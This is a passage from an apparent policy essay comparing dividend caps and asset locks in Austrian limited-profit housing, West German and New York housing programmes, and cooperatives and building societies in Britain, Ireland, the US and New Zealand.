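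Owners could escape this limit by turning retained surpluses into share capital, which would increase K. Section 10 therefore excludes such amounts. JUSLINE's *RS Vwgh 1994/11/29 94/05/0114* (1994) summarises a case in which an association based its dividends for two years on capital of 524m schillings instead of the correct 75m. At a rate of 3.5%, the difference would have given the owners an extra 15.7m schillings a year. The Supreme Administrative Court reasoned that profits should in principle remain available for limited-profit purposes (JUSLINE, 1994).

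A member who leaves the association, or whose association closes, gets back only the money they paid in and a share of that year's distributable profit. JUSLINE's *Art. 1 § 11 WGG Behandlung des Vermögens bei Auflösung der Bauvereinigung* requires the assets remaining after a closure to stay in limited-profit housing, and the regional government decides where they go. Owners can sell their shares only at nominal value, so they cannot get the retained surplus by selling either.

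The act also restricts how the association uses the money it keeps. Under *Art. 1 § 7 WGG Geschäftskreis*, as published by JUSLINE, it must use its equity mainly to build, manage and thoroughly renovate ordinary homes of up to 150 square metres. A 2016 amendment permanently tied this equity to limited-profit housing for the benefit of present and future residents. Prader and Pittl explain in their commentary, *WGG Wohnungsgemeinnützigkeitsgesetz*, that a shareholders' resolution that breaks the act's mandatory rules is void, and that any single shareholder can challenge it.

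Every housing association must belong to an auditing association, which checks each year whether its members have obeyed the act and spent their money efficiently. A representative of the regional government attends the meeting where the auditors present their findings, and the government can order further checks or reclaim its subsidies. The auditing association is also the sector's own federation, so it might be too lenient with its members, but the regional government's separate powers reduce that risk.

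These terms are unattractive to an ordinary investor. Someone who paid in €1m in 1990 would still have a claim to only €1m today, although inflation has greatly reduced what that sum can buy. The owners, such as cooperative members, municipalities and employers, mostly invest for the sake of the housing. An institutional owner may also value its stake in its accounts at up to its share of the association's book equity, though it could never sell the stake for that much.

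### One building and the next

The CIRIEC working paper describes the typical financing of a new building in Vienna with 10,000 square metres of floor space. The land costs €3m and the construction €20m.

| Source of money | Amount | Share of cost | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loan | €12.85m | 56% | Repaid over 30 years |
| Loan from the city | €6.0m | 26% | 1% interest; repayment starts after the bank loan ends |
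| The association's own equity | €3.5m | 15% | Up to 3.5% interest, charged in the rent |
| Tenants' down-payments | €0.65m | 3% | Returned on departure, less 1% for each year |

Lenders provide 82% of the money. Their risk is low because the homes are cheaper than others nearby and seldom stand empty. The bank's risk is lower still because the association repays the bank before it repays the city. An established association can take the €3.5m of equity from past surpluses, so it doesn't need new shareholders.

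At the 1.5% interest that the working paper assumes, the bank loan costs about €535,000 a year. Interest on the city's loan adds €60,000, and interest on the association's equity adds €122,500. Together these come to about €6 per square metre a month, or €420 for a 70-square-metre flat, before maintenance, administration, service charges and tax. A tenant in that flat also makes a down-payment of €4,550 and would get €4,095 back after ten years.

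Over 30 years, the association earns about €3.7m in interest on its own money, slightly more than it put in. The largest surplus comes after it has repaid both loans, usually 35 to 40 years after completion. It can then charge the base rent, which was €1.95 per square metre a month in 2022 and rises with consumer prices. For this building, that is €234,000 a year. The association can also still charge interest on the equity it used to buy the land, which adds up to €105,000.

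The building now produces a surplus of up to €339,000 a year, enough to supply the €3.5m of equity for a second one in a little over ten years. An association with ten such buildings could start a new one almost every year. If the association had €3m of share capital, its owners could take about 3% of the surplus as dividends, and the rest would go into housing. The borrowing arrangement is the same as the one described earlier for a capped landlord, except that retained surpluses have replaced nearly all the shareholders' money.

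Tenants in the older building pay more than its current costs so that the association can build homes for other people. Someone whose rent has paid off a building's loans over thirty years might reasonably object, although the change to base rent usually lowers the monthly payment by €0.50 to €1.50 per square metre, and earlier tenants helped to finance the building.

The arrangement takes decades to become self-sustaining. A new association has no debt-free buildings and must find its first equity elsewhere. Construction costs can also rise faster than the consumer prices that determine the base rent, so the rent from each old building covers less of the cost of a new one. Austria's large stock of limited-profit housing is therefore partly due to an early start.

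### Scale and rents

The associations had about 200,000 rented homes in 1971 and 660,000 in 2020. They completed between 13,000 and 19,000 homes a year over those five decades, including homes for sale. They built about half of Austria's existing owner-occupied flats. The associations grew under a dividend cap, so a cap does not in itself prevent a sector from raising money to build on a national scale.

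In 2021, tenants of Austria's limited-profit housing associations paid an average of €7.40 per square metre a month including service charges, compared with €9.60 in the private sector. Comparing these averages can mislead, because the two groups of homes differ in age, size and location. Michael Klien and Gerhard Streicher of the Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO) adjusted for location, size, quality and year of construction in a 2021 study commissioned by the associations' federation. According to the federation's summary of the study, the associations' rents were €2.30 per square metre lower, or about 20%, after these adjustments.

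The saving came to about €1.2bn a year across all 650,000 tenant households in the study. The poorest two fifths of households received 47% of it and the richest fifth 14%. Buyers of the associations' homes saved another €122m a year in financing costs, but over half of that went to the richest two fifths.

Klien and Streicher attribute most of the difference in rents to cost-based pricing, but acknowledge that tax exemption and access to cheap loans and public land also help. The federation has an interest in this conclusion. The adjusted comparison measures how much less tenants pay, but it does not separate the effect of the profit limit from that of the subsidies. For-profit builders can also get public loans in most regions, which somewhat supports the federation's interpretation. The €1.2bn figure assumes that private rents would stay the same if 650,000 more households had to pay them.

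The study's estimates for the wider economy depend more heavily on assumptions. The study estimates that the associations add €640m a year to national output in one scenario and €980m in another. The higher estimate assumes that some of their homes are additional to what private builders would have supplied, so it is not evidence that capped companies increase the housing stock.

The lock on the homes deliberately allows some sales to tenants. Since 1994, many tenants who made a large enough down-payment have had the right to buy their flat, and they can now do so after five years. By 2020 they had bought about 48,000 of some 200,000 eligible homes. The act's rent rules continue to apply if an association sells a rented flat to another landlord, but they end if the sitting tenant buys it. The association must reinvest the proceeds, so the tenants, not the shareholders, gain from these sales.

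### Attempts to buy the associations

The average association manages about 5,000 homes. If it owned them all and each were worth only €100,000 after debts, it would have net assets of €500m, but its owners may be able to sell their shares for just €3m. The gap is much larger than in the earlier example of a company with twenty years of retained reserves. Schwetz, in *Anteilstransaktionen an gemeinnützigen Bauvereinigungen*, compares an association's capital to that of a foundation, because the owners can neither distribute it nor receive it when they leave.

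A buyer could not lawfully take out the €500m through dividends or a resale. But control might still be valuable to someone who hoped to buy the flats cheaply, direct contracts to a related builder or profit from a future change in the law. To prevent some of this, Austrian law keeps people from the construction industry out of dominant positions in an association and limits managers' pay.

The regional government must also consent before shares change hands. Under *Art. 1 § 10a WGG* (JUSLINE), the company register may record a new owner only with proof of this consent. No consent is needed when someone buys a share at nominal value in order to rent a home, since cooperatives would otherwise need permission for every new tenant.

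In 2017, shares in a Vienna housing association with capital of €6.03m were transferred twice. With dividends limited to 3.5% of capital, the association's owners could have received only about €211,000 a year. The Vienna regional government refused its consent in September 2018, but the buyer was already registered as the majority owner, and the auditing association took the dispute to the Supreme Court, according to the decision published on JUSLINE. In June 2019, Vienna's administrative court upheld a refusal of consent to a share transfer.

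Buyers could also acquire an association indirectly, by buying the company that owned its shares. The Austrian parliament closed this route retroactively. As the Supreme Administrative Court explains in a decision on JUSLINE, the law now makes clear that indirect purchases also need consent, such as buying a company whose main purpose is to hold shares in associations. The Football Association never gained similar control over Tottenham Hotspur's holding company.

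Since August 2019, a region has also been able to take over an association's shares. Under JUSLINE's *Art. 1 § 36b WGG Übernahme von Anteilsrechten*, the region pays the former owners only the money they put in and their share of distributable profit, then decides whether to run the association or sell the shares. Schwetz (2019), in *Wirtschaftliche und rechtliche Implikationen*, calls this the most severe of several sanctions against owners who break the rules. Schwetz advised on the amendment, so he knows it well but is not entirely impartial.

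The statute has not always been enforced promptly. In 2021 the Verwaltungsgericht Wien, Vienna's administrative court, approved a group of share acquisitions because the regional government had failed to decide on them in time. One dated from December 2008, so its ownership had been unsettled for twelve years, a delay that is hard on honest buyers and can help dishonest ones.

Parliament has also removed the limit when it suited the government. In 2001 it ended the limited-profit status of housing companies that belonged to the federal state. Three years later the government sold about 60,000 of their flats to a private consortium for €961m. Parliament changed the law because it hindered a sale the state wanted, not because the companies were looking for new shareholders.

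### Higher interest rates

Completions have fallen since interest rates and construction costs rose sharply in 2022. In the example above, a rise in the bank's interest rate from 1.5% to 4% would add €208,000 to the association's yearly payments, or about €120 a month to the rent of a 70-square-metre flat. The association can't absorb the increase permanently, because the law forbids rents below cost. It may charge less than cost at first and recover the difference later, but rents must reach full cost within 20 years.

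Vienna makes this harder by separately capping net rents in homes built with its loans. The cap was €5.25 per square metre in 2022, and the financing costs in the example exceed it even at 1.5% interest. A project like this would have needed more of its own equity or cheaper public money to qualify.

For-profit developers also cut back, which suggests that the dividend cap was not the main cause. In 2024 the federal government responded to the shortage by promising the regions an extra €1bn for housing, and it left the cap on shareholders' returns in place.

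The main proposal at that time to change the cap would have tightened it. A motion of July 2024, Parlament Österreich's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Wohnungsgemeinnützigkeitsgesetz (WGG) 1979 geändert wird*, would have let the 3.5% rate fall when bond yields were low. With a yield of 3%, the rate would have dropped to 2%. Interest on the equity in the Vienna building would have fallen from €122,500 to €70,000 a year, which would have reduced rents but left less money for the next project. The dividend limit would also have fallen, because it uses the same rate. The motion did not become law, and the rate was still 3.5% in April 2025.

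### Germany: abolition without a search for capital

In 1940 the German government, which then ruled Austria, issued a statute that governed limited-profit housing in both countries. West Germany kept the law after the war, and Austria replaced its version in 1979. West German companies could pay dividends of at most 4% on paid-up capital. They also had to charge cost-based rents, keep building and return no more than the original investment to shareholders who left. In exchange, they were exempt from corporation tax and several other taxes. By the late 1980s about 1,800 of these companies had more than three million homes.

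The largest was Neue Heimat, a group owned by the trade unions. In February 1982 the magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that several of its senior managers had secretly profited from companies that did business with the group and its tenants. The 4% limit on dividends had not prevented this, because the money reached the managers through contracts. Austria's rules on pay and on links with the construction industry are aimed at the same weakness.

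Neue Heimat also had heavy debts. It had bought large amounts of land and built homes that it struggled to sell when demand weakened. In 1986 the unions sold it to a Berlin baker for one mark, then took it back within weeks, and public bodies later bought much of its housing. The group needed capital, but its losses would have deterred most investors under any dividend rule. The dividend limit arguably made it even harder to find a rescuer.

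In 1988, as part of a general tax reform, the federal parliament passed a law that ended both the tax exemption and the special housing statute, with effect from 1990. The government wanted to cut tax rates and pay for part of the cuts by ending exemptions. It also believed that the post-war housing shortage was over and that tax-exempt landlords had an unfair advantage over private ones. The scandal had left the sector with few defenders. Cooperatives that rented mainly to their own members could keep their exemption.

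A shortage of capital therefore appears to have played little part in the decision to end the limit. The law applied to all 1,800 companies, most of which were not in financial trouble, and its purpose was to raise tax revenue, not to help them find shareholders. The federal government had also stopped funding new social rental housing in 1986, so it expected the companies to need less capital in future. That forecast proved poor, because migration and German reunification created a new housing shortage within a few years.

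The owners could now receive the full value of the homes, and many were public bodies with budget deficits. In 2004 Berlin sold GSW, which had about 65,000 homes, for €405m to two American investors, who also took on its debts. That year a federal pension insurer sold GAGFAH, with about 80,000 homes, to the American investment firm Fortress. Both companies now belong to Vonovia, Germany's largest listed landlord.

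The sales raised money for the sellers and did not pay for new homes, which fits the view that owners want the value a limit has kept from them. But GSW and GAGFAH were sold fourteen years after the limit ended, so Parliament probably did not abolish it with these deals in mind. Many municipalities never sold their companies, which suggests that an owner with a housing purpose may keep to that purpose without a legal lock, at least while its finances are sound.

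Since January 2025, German landlords have again been able to get tax relief for limited-profit housing. Under the new rules, a landlord serves a charitable purpose if it permanently lets homes below market rent to people under an income limit. Like other charities, it may then pay no dividends to private owners. The old law allowed dividends of up to 4%, so the new status is stricter towards investors, and it reaches fewer tenants. Supporters of a broader scheme also wanted investment grants for landlords that limited their dividends and sold such homes only to similar companies. Without grants or a large stock of old buildings, a new landlord will struggle to raise its initial equity, which Austrian associations can fund from retained surpluses.

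### New York: an exit after twenty years

New York State adopted its Limited-Profit Housing Companies Law in 1955, creating the programme usually called Mitchell-Lama after its two legislative sponsors. The state or city lent developers at least 90% of a building's cost at low interest over several decades and reduced its property tax. In return, developers accepted a 6% limit on dividends on their equity, which the state later raised, and the government controlled rents and set income limits for tenants. Some buildings were cooperatives, whose residents could sell their shares only at a restricted price.

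The original law bound owners for 35 years. In the late 1950s the legislature shortened this to 20 years for later projects, to attract more private developers. After that period, an owner could repay the public loan early and leave the programme. This is good evidence that investors resist a permanent cap. Even with cheap loans and tax relief, many wanted a chance to own an unrestricted building eventually.

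The option to leave became very valuable when New York's property market recovered. Suppose a developer put $1m into a $10m building and received a capped dividend of $60,000 a year. If the building was worth $25m without restrictions after twenty years, and $7m of debt remained, the owner could gain $18m by leaving, as much as 300 years of dividends.

Owners have taken more than 30,000 apartments out of the programme, mainly because rents were higher on the open market. Most of these apartments were in New York City, and many left from the 1990s onwards. Buildings completed before 1974 usually came under the city's ordinary rent regulation when they left, which protected existing tenants from the steepest increases. Tenants in newer buildings did not have this protection.

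In the best-known attempt to cash in, the owners of Starrett City, a Brooklyn development with 5,881 apartments, agreed in 2007 to sell it for $1.3bn, or about $221,000 per apartment. Federal and state officials blocked the deal because they doubted that the buyer could repay its loans without raising rents sharply. Because the development depended on federal subsidies, officials had a power over it that they lacked over many other buildings.

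Residents of cooperatives have also been tempted to leave the program. At Southbridge Towers in Lower Manhattan, which has about 1,650 apartments, the owners voted to leave in 2014, which allowed them to sell at market prices. The vote narrowly passed the two-thirds threshold, which the state has since raised to 80%. Residents who opposed leaving argued that taxpayers had paid for the low prices and that future families should benefit too.

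Some departing owners did need money to repair ageing buildings. But the city has offered owners new low-interest loans if they promise to stay in the programme for many more years, and owners of numerous buildings have accepted, so repairs could be funded without ending the cap. An owner who left could also borrow against the building's higher value and take the cash, with no obligation to spend it on housing.

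### The three systems compared

| | Austria | West Germany | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend limit on paid-in equity | 3.5% since at least 2004; at most 5% | 4% | 6% at first |
| Main source of money | Bank and public loans | Bank and public loans | Public loans |
| Who could end the limit | Parliament | Parliament | The owner, usually after 20 years |
| What happened | The limit remains, except at the former federal companies | Parliament abolished it from 1990 | More than 30,000 apartments left |
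| Who gained from removal | The state, from the 2004 sale | The owners, including many public bodies | The owners, and residents in some cooperatives |

The limited-profit housing systems in Austria, Germany and New York all built homes on a large scale under a profit cap, mainly with borrowed money. This contradicts the broad claim that the need for capital makes caps untenable, but not the narrower claim that it does so for risky companies.

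New York's legislators had to offer an exit to get private developers to invest. Austria did not need one, partly because the owners of its limited-profit housing companies included many municipalities, cooperatives and other bodies that wanted the homes more than the profit. A government that copied only Austria's dividend formula, without such owners or decades of retained surpluses, might face the same demand for an exit as New York did.

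The contrast between Austria and New York supports the idea that a cap lasts longer when its beneficiaries cannot remove it. Both had cheap loans and steady rents, but Austrian shareholders who wanted the market value of their company's homes had to get past a regional government, the courts and a national statute, while a New York landlord mostly had to wait and repay the loan.

Germany fits that view less well. Its companies had a statutory lock and long-term loans. The law stopped the owners from removing the cap, but the government removed it because it wanted the tax revenue. Austria's federal companies lost theirs in much the same way. The remaining Austrian associations house about one in six of the country's households, which probably gives them more political protection than any clause in the act.

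## Cooperatives: who gains when the limit on capital is lifted?

A cooperative pays its members mainly as customers, suppliers or workers, so it can limit the return on their shares and still give them most of its profit. If the members turn it into an ordinary company, it distributes profit according to the shares they hold instead of how much they buy, supply or work. The current members also usually acquire reserves that earlier members helped to build.

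### Interest on shares and dividends on purchases

In 1844 a group of working people in Rochdale, a mill town in northern England, saved for a year to open a shop. Each contributed £1, about a week and a half's wages for a skilled worker, according to the *Guidance Notes to the Co-operative Principles* from the International Co-operative Alliance (ICA), the worldwide federation of cooperatives. The society paid fixed interest on shares, at a rate that later settled at 5%. It divided the remaining surplus among members in proportion to their purchases, a payment they called the dividend even though it did not depend on their shares.

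Suppose a society has £10,000 of share capital, on which it pays 5%, and its members buy £40,000 of goods a year. If it makes a surplus of £2,500 and retains nothing, it pays £500 in interest and has £2,000 left for dividends, or 5p for each pound spent. A member with £10 of shares who buys £400 of food receives 50p in interest and a dividend of £20. A member with £1,000 of shares who buys nothing receives £50. If the surplus doubles, the shopper's dividend rises to £45, but the investor still receives £50. The society gives the residual claim to its customers, whereas an Austrian housing association keeps most of it away from private owners.

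The cooperative movement has loosened its own rule on returns to capital, partly because of the need for capital. Before 1995, the ICA's principles allowed share capital "only a strictly limited rate of interest, if any". A review in the 1930s had defined a fair rate as the lowest that would raise the necessary funds. The current third principle says that members usually receive limited compensation, if any, on the capital they must subscribe to join. Members who invest more than that may earn a market return. The ICA says the principle has many qualifications in order to give leeway to cooperatives that need a lot of capital, such as industrial, agricultural and financial ones.

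The 1995 meeting also strengthened the principle by adding, at the French delegation's request, that at least part of a cooperative's capital is usually common property. The wording may change again. According to GEO, an American publisher on cooperatives, the ICA is consulting its members on the statement that contains the principles.

### British, Italian and American rules

British law sets no maximum rate that a cooperative can pay on invested money. A society cannot register as a cooperative if it aims to make profits mainly to pay interest, dividends or bonuses on that money, but it can pay a very high rate as long as that is not its main purpose. The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, traces this rule to 1939 in its consultation paper *Review of the Co-operative and Community Benefit Societies Act 2014* (2024). Fraudsters were then selling worthless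 shares to the public, and Parliament did not want them to use cooperatives to do it.

The FCA, which registers societies, fills the gap with guidance. It expects a society to pay the lowest rate that will raise the money, announce the rate in advance, and not increase it if profits turn out better than expected. Some model rules set a maximum of 5% or three percentage points above base rate, whichever is higher. In a survey of 192 societies that the Law Commission cites, 14% paid no interest and 10% hoped to pay more than 7.5%.

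The limit on interest does not fully protect a cooperative's reserves. If the cooperative dissolves, its members may be able to divide its assets, unless its rules require the assets to go elsewhere. Members can also vote to convert it into a company. In 1997 the financier Andrew Regan tried to buy the Co-operative Wholesale Society, the movement's biggest business, for about £1.2bn. The bid collapsed, and in 2002 Parliament made conversions harder. At least half of the eligible members must now vote, and three quarters of those voting must agree.

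Once a community benefit society has adopted the statutory asset lock, its members can never remove it. The *Co-operatives, Mutuals and Friendly Societies Act 2023* lets the Treasury offer cooperatives a similar lock, but the Treasury had made no regulations for this by September 2024. The act also permits regulations that compensate members for the property rights they lose. Fair compensation would be hard to calculate, because most members would lose only the chance of a windfall if the society ever converted.

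Italy restricts both the return cooperatives pay on capital and the use of their reserves. A cooperative that wants the full tax advantages may not pay dividends above the rate on postal savings bonds plus 2.5 percentage points. It must retain at least 30% of its profit, pay 3% to a fund that promotes other cooperatives, and never divide its reserves among its members. If it closes or becomes a company, the fund receives what remains after members have recovered their capital. Since 1992 Italian cooperatives have been able to admit investor members, who may earn up to two percentage points more than ordinary members. Some have instead raised outside money through subsidiaries, such as the listed insurer Unipol.

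In the United States, the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 allows farmers to sell their produce jointly without breaking competition law. According to the text on govinfo, the US government's document service, an association must give each member only one vote, however many shares they own, or pay dividends of no more than 8% a year on its capital, or both. An association that gives large shareholders extra votes must keep to the 8% limit, while one with equal votes can pay investors any return. In either case, it may not trade more produce for non-members than for members.

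| | UK cooperative society | Italian cooperative with full tax advantages | US farm association under Capper-Volstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the return on capital | No figure in statute; FCA guidance | Postal bond rate plus 2.5 points | 8%, unless each member has only one vote |
| Can members divide the reserves? | Often, on dissolution or conversion | No | These conditions do not prevent it |

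### Why cooperatives run short of equity

In *The Future of U.S. Agricultural Cooperatives* (1995), the agricultural economist Michael Cook made the widely used argument that members' rights to a traditional cooperative's assets are vague, and that the resulting conflicts become harder to manage as the business ages. New members may share in assets that earlier members financed. Members may also leave before an investment has paid for itself, which economists call the horizon problem.

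Suppose a cooperative could invest £1,000 per member in a plant that earns each of them £120 a year indefinitely, or pay out the £1,000 now. Members value future money at a discount rate of 8%. A member who will leave in T years and get nothing back for the plant values the investment at

£120 × [1 − 1.08^(−T)]/0.08.

The table compares this member with one who will get the £1,000 back on leaving and one who can sell their stake for its full value of £1,500.

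| Years until the member leaves | Nothing back | £1,000 back | Sale at full value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | £479 | £1,160 | £1,500 |
| 10 | £805 | £1,268 | £1,500 |
| 20 | £1,178 | £1,393 | £1,500 |

If members get nothing back when they leave, anyone who expects to leave within about fourteen years would do better to vote for the payout, even though the plant is a good investment. The right to recover the £1,000 solves this problem in the example, but not for a plant that earned only slightly more than 8% and took many years to start production.

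Making reserves indivisible is the best protection against a cooperative's conversion, but members get nothing back from these reserves when they leave, so older members are less willing to add to them. Indivisible reserves are, however, safer capital than shares that members can withdraw. ICA's *Full List of the Matters highlighted ‘for future consideration’* (2026) advises cooperatives to ensure that nobody can distribute their reserves, so that accountants treat them as equity that absorbs losses.

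Members also hold too much of their wealth in one industry. A dairy farmer with a £500,000 farm and £50,000 in a milk-processing cooperative has both investments in dairy. An investment fund could hold the same £50,000 stake alongside hundreds of unrelated shares, so it would accept a lower return. Cook thought ageing cooperatives would have to close or convert, carry on with their problems unresolved, or restructure, for example by selling members tradable rights to deliver their crops.

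Henry Hansmann doubted that capital was the main difficulty and gave more weight to conflicts among members with different interests. In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), he argued that a firm tends to belong to whichever group can own it at the lowest total cost, including the cost of dealing with everyone who is not an owner. Farmers mostly want the same thing from a grain store, so they can run one together fairly easily, and American farmers have jointly owned businesses as capital-intensive as oil refineries and fertiliser plants. Hansmann also suggested that mutual banks and insurers arose because customers could not trust investor-owned ones, and that this advantage shrank once governments regulated the industry. On that account, members might convert a mutual because they no longer needed it.

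Cook, Fabio Chaddad and Thomas Heckelei later tested whether cooperatives were short of capital in *Testing for the Presence of Financial Constraints in US Agricultural Cooperatives* (2005). Using data on more than a thousand cooperatives during the 1990s, they found that those with more cash invested more, even after allowing for expected profits. This would be expected if outside finance were hard to get, but it is indirect evidence, because managers who like to expand would also spend extra cash. The economists Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales have shown that firms with ample finance can show the same pattern.

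### Building societies and their windfalls

British building societies are lenders that their savers and borrowers own and control, as members do in a cooperative, although the societies have their own legislation and do not register as cooperatives. Between 1989 and 2000, ten converted or sold themselves to banks, using the 1986 law that had opened up their reserves. Six listed their shares on the stock market.

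| Society | Year listed | Free shares for each qualifying member | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | 1989 | 100 | Santander bought it in 2004 |
| Alliance & Leicester | 1997 | 250 | Santander bought it in 2008 |
| Halifax | 1997 | At least 200 | Merged into HBOS in 2001, which Lloyds rescued in 2009 |
| Woolwich | 1997 | At least 450 | Barclays bought it in 2000 |
| Northern Rock | 1997 | 500 | The government nationalised it in 2008 |
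| Bradford & Bingley | 2000 | 250 | The government nationalised it in 2008 and sold its branches to Santander |

Abbey National's directors said they needed capital to compete with the big banks and offer new services. They had a reasonable case, because a building society could add to its reserves only from profit and faced legal limits on its business and borrowing. The conversion raised new money because Abbey sold additional shares at £1.30 each. At that price, a member's 100 free shares were worth £130.

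By 1997 the case for converting building societies to raise capital was weaker. For six years societies had been able to sell permanent interest-bearing shares, which absorb losses but pay a fixed return. Halifax, the largest society, was already well capitalised. When it listed, it gave more than seven million members shares worth over £2,000 on average and raised little or no new capital. Two years later it returned about £1.5bn of surplus capital to its shareholders. The Bank of England estimated the windfalls from the 1997 conversions, which included the insurer Norwich Union, at about £35bn.

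People opened accounts with small deposits in the hope that a society would convert and pay them a windfall. The press called them carpetbaggers. In late 1997 Nationwide, the largest society that wanted to stay mutual, began requiring new members to assign any future windfall to charity, and most other societies adopted similar rules. Nationwide's existing members still had a great deal to gain, and in 1998 they only narrowly rejected conversion.

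No building society has converted since Bradford & Bingley. If societies had converted mainly because they needed capital, the charity rule should have made little difference, since a converted society could still have sold new shares. But the rule was not the only change, since many of the societies with the most to distribute had already converted, and the later troubles of the converted banks made the idea less attractive. The British parliamentary group that attributed conversions to the drive for new capital may therefore be partly right about the early ones, but its explanation fits Halifax poorly.

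Customers seem to have paid part of the cost of conversion. *The Effect of UK Building Society Conversion on Pricing Behaviour* (Shelagh Heffernan, 2005) compared interest rates on savings and mortgages at converted societies with those at societies that remained mutual, and found that the converted firms changed their prices in ways that favoured shareholders over customers. A long-standing customer who received £2,000 of shares might still have gained overall, but somebody who joined the year after conversion would have faced the worse rates without receiving any free shares.

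Northern Rock did use its freedom to raise outside money, but mostly by borrowing. By 2007 retail savings supplied only about a quarter of its funding. A building society could not have relied so heavily on financial markets, because the law required it to raise at least half of its funds from members. When the markets stopped lending that year, Northern Rock suffered the first run on a British bank in well over a century. Mutual ownership did not guarantee prudence, though, since several building societies also got into trouble during the crisis.

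### Kerry's farmers buy an ingredients business

In 1986 Kerry Co-operative Creameries, a dairy business owned by farmers in south-west Ireland, transferred its operations to a new company, Kerry Group plc. The cooperative received a majority of the shares, and the company sold others to farmers, staff and the public. Unlike the building societies in 1997, Kerry had immediate uses for new capital. It bought two American ingredients makers, Beatreme for about $130m in 1988 and DCA for about $400m in 1994. It borrowed part of the money, but having listed shares made borrowing easier and also allowed it to issue more shares to reduce its debts.

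The cooperative's rules required it to keep a majority of the company. Its members relaxed the rule in 1996 and exchanged some of their shares in the cooperative for shares in the company. In December 2024 they voted to distribute most of the remaining stake, worth more than €1bn. They also voted for the cooperative to buy the group's Irish dairy business in stages for about €500m. The farmers who had financed a global food company thus took most of the proceeds and again had a dairy cooperative.

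Kerry is good evidence for the capital explanation, with two qualifications. First, the distribution was based on shares held in the cooperative rather than milk delivered, so shareholders who had long since given up farming gained too. Second, Arla, a dairy cooperative that began in Denmark and Sweden, has grown larger than Kerry through mergers with other cooperatives, retained profit and debt. This suggests that Kerry probably didn't need outside shareholders to remain a dairy, though it may have needed them to become an ingredients company.

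American evidence points more towards members' own gains. In *The Conversion of Cooperatives to Publicly Held Corporations* (1991), Robert Collins examined the finances of a few farm cooperatives that had become companies. He judged that members' wish to obtain the market value of their stakes explained the conversions better than a shortage of equity did. The sample was very small, and the two motives are hard to separate because members who can't sell their stakes have less reason to provide capital (the horizon problem).

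### Outside money without votes

CHS, the largest American farm cooperative, sells grain, fuel and fertiliser. It began to list preferred shares on Nasdaq in 2003 and had almost $2.3bn of them outstanding by the late 2010s. The shares pay fixed or capped rates of between 6.75% and 8% and carry almost no voting rights. Rates that can vary with the market are capped at 8%, the same figure as in the Capper-Volstead Act.

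CHS pays about $169m a year in dividends on these shares. In its 2023 financial year it made a record profit of about $1.9bn, but its preferred shareholders received no more than they would have in a mediocre year. They accept this because CHS must pay them before it distributes anything on its members' equity, and because its refineries and grain terminals generate income in most years. The research venture described earlier has no such income to offer investors.

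Nationwide did something similar in 2013, when it sold £550m of "core capital deferred shares". The directors decide each year whether to pay anything on them, up to a limit set by the society, and the Law Commission reports that they have paid a steady return of around 10% a year. Nationwide remained mutual, and in 2024 it paid nearly £3bn for the bank Virgin Money, which owned what was left of Northern Rock's business.

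Some mutuals do not want such capital. A 2015 British law recognised deferred shares for mutual insurers and friendly societies, but when the Treasury consulted on the detailed rules, respondents said they had no plans to issue any. The shares would not have counted towards the capital that insurance regulation requires.

Fonterra, New Zealand's dairy cooperative, raised money from outside investors without giving them votes in the cooperative. Its farmers had to hold shares in proportion to the milk they supplied, and Fonterra had to buy the shares back when they left or produced less. After a drought in the 2007–08 season, these buybacks cost it more than NZ$700m. In 2012 it let farmers trade shares among themselves and created a listed fund, which raised NZ$525m from the public. The fund's units pay the same dividends as farmers' shares, and their value rises and falls with the business.

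Fonterra therefore kept farmers in control but did not limit investors' returns. The ICA regards cooperatives with listed outside equity as hybrids and warns that investors must not take control from members. Fonterra's farmers evidently had similar worries, because in 2021 they approved a new structure that restricted the fund to 10% of the shares. Their own shares, which only farmers could now buy, later traded well below the price of the fund's units. The difference roughly shows how much value farmers gave up to keep outsiders from buying a larger part of the cooperative.

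In 2025 Fonterra's farmers approved the sale of its consumer brands to the French company Lactalis for about NZ$3.8bn. Fonterra planned to pay out NZ$2 a share, or about NZ$3.2bn in total. Critics said this gave up long-term profit for immediate cash, as the horizon problem would predict. Fonterra replied that it could earn more by focusing on ingredients. Farmers could already sell their shares by then, although only to one another, so the horizon problem should have been milder than in a traditional cooperative.

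### Which explanation fits

| | Short of capital beforehand? | New outside capital | Who received the accumulated value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbey National, 1989 | To some extent, for expansion | Yes, from a share sale | Current members |
| Halifax, 1997 | Little sign of it | Little or none at listing | Current members |
| Kerry, 1986 | Yes, for acquisitions | Yes | The cooperative, later its shareholders |
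| CHS, from 2003 | It wanted more permanent equity | Almost $2.3bn | Members kept it |
| Fonterra, 2012 | It needed stable rather than new capital | NZ$525m | Farmers, with a share for the fund's investors |

The building societies that converted in 1997 fit the self-interest explanation best. They were strong enough to give away billions of pounds of shares, and conversions stopped after many new members had lost the right to a windfall. Several million people, mostly ordinary savers and borrowers, could each vote themselves £2,000, far less than the HealthNet executives gained.

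Some cooperatives, such as Kerry, do convert to raise capital and then use it. But CHS and Nationwide raised large sums without giving investors the residual claim, so it is hard to argue that every growing cooperative must convert. Both had established businesses with substantial assets, as one would expect from the view that stresses law and borrowing. The law also mattered in Britain, where societies started to convert soon after Parliament made their reserves accessible. Members of Italian cooperatives have much less reason to convert, because they would have to give up the cooperative's reserves.

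### The review of British society law

In 2024, the Law Commission proposed replacing the 1939 rule with a direct limit on interest. A society could pay no more than it needs to obtain funding, and never more than a reasonable rate. The limit would cover loans as well as shares, so that investors could not avoid it by calling their money a loan. The Law Commission recognises that the rate needed to fund a risky business could be very high. The reasonableness requirement might therefore leave some risky cooperatives without any finance, as people who think risk capital needs large gains would expect.

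In other respects the proposals are looser than the FCA's guidance. A society could set its rate without announcing it in advance, and could take its profits into account. The Commission also questions whether members should be barred from selling shares at a gain, partly because a limit on interest would restrain the price. Members could still sell at a gain in some cases, since buyers content with a 5% return would pay £1.60 for a £1 share that pays 8p a year.

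Some of the people the Commission consulted wanted a new type of share for outside investors. Others said they had no trouble raising large amounts. The Commission could not see a clear need for one, because societies can already issue transferable shares to people who do not use their services.

It also proposes letting societies protect themselves better. A cooperative could require a larger majority for conversion than the law does, and it could choose the lock that all community benefit societies would have automatically. The best time to adopt an optional lock is at the beginning, when there are few reserves to give up. Once a society has built up large reserves, like the company with £50m in the earlier example, members who voted for the lock would be giving up a large payment to themselves.

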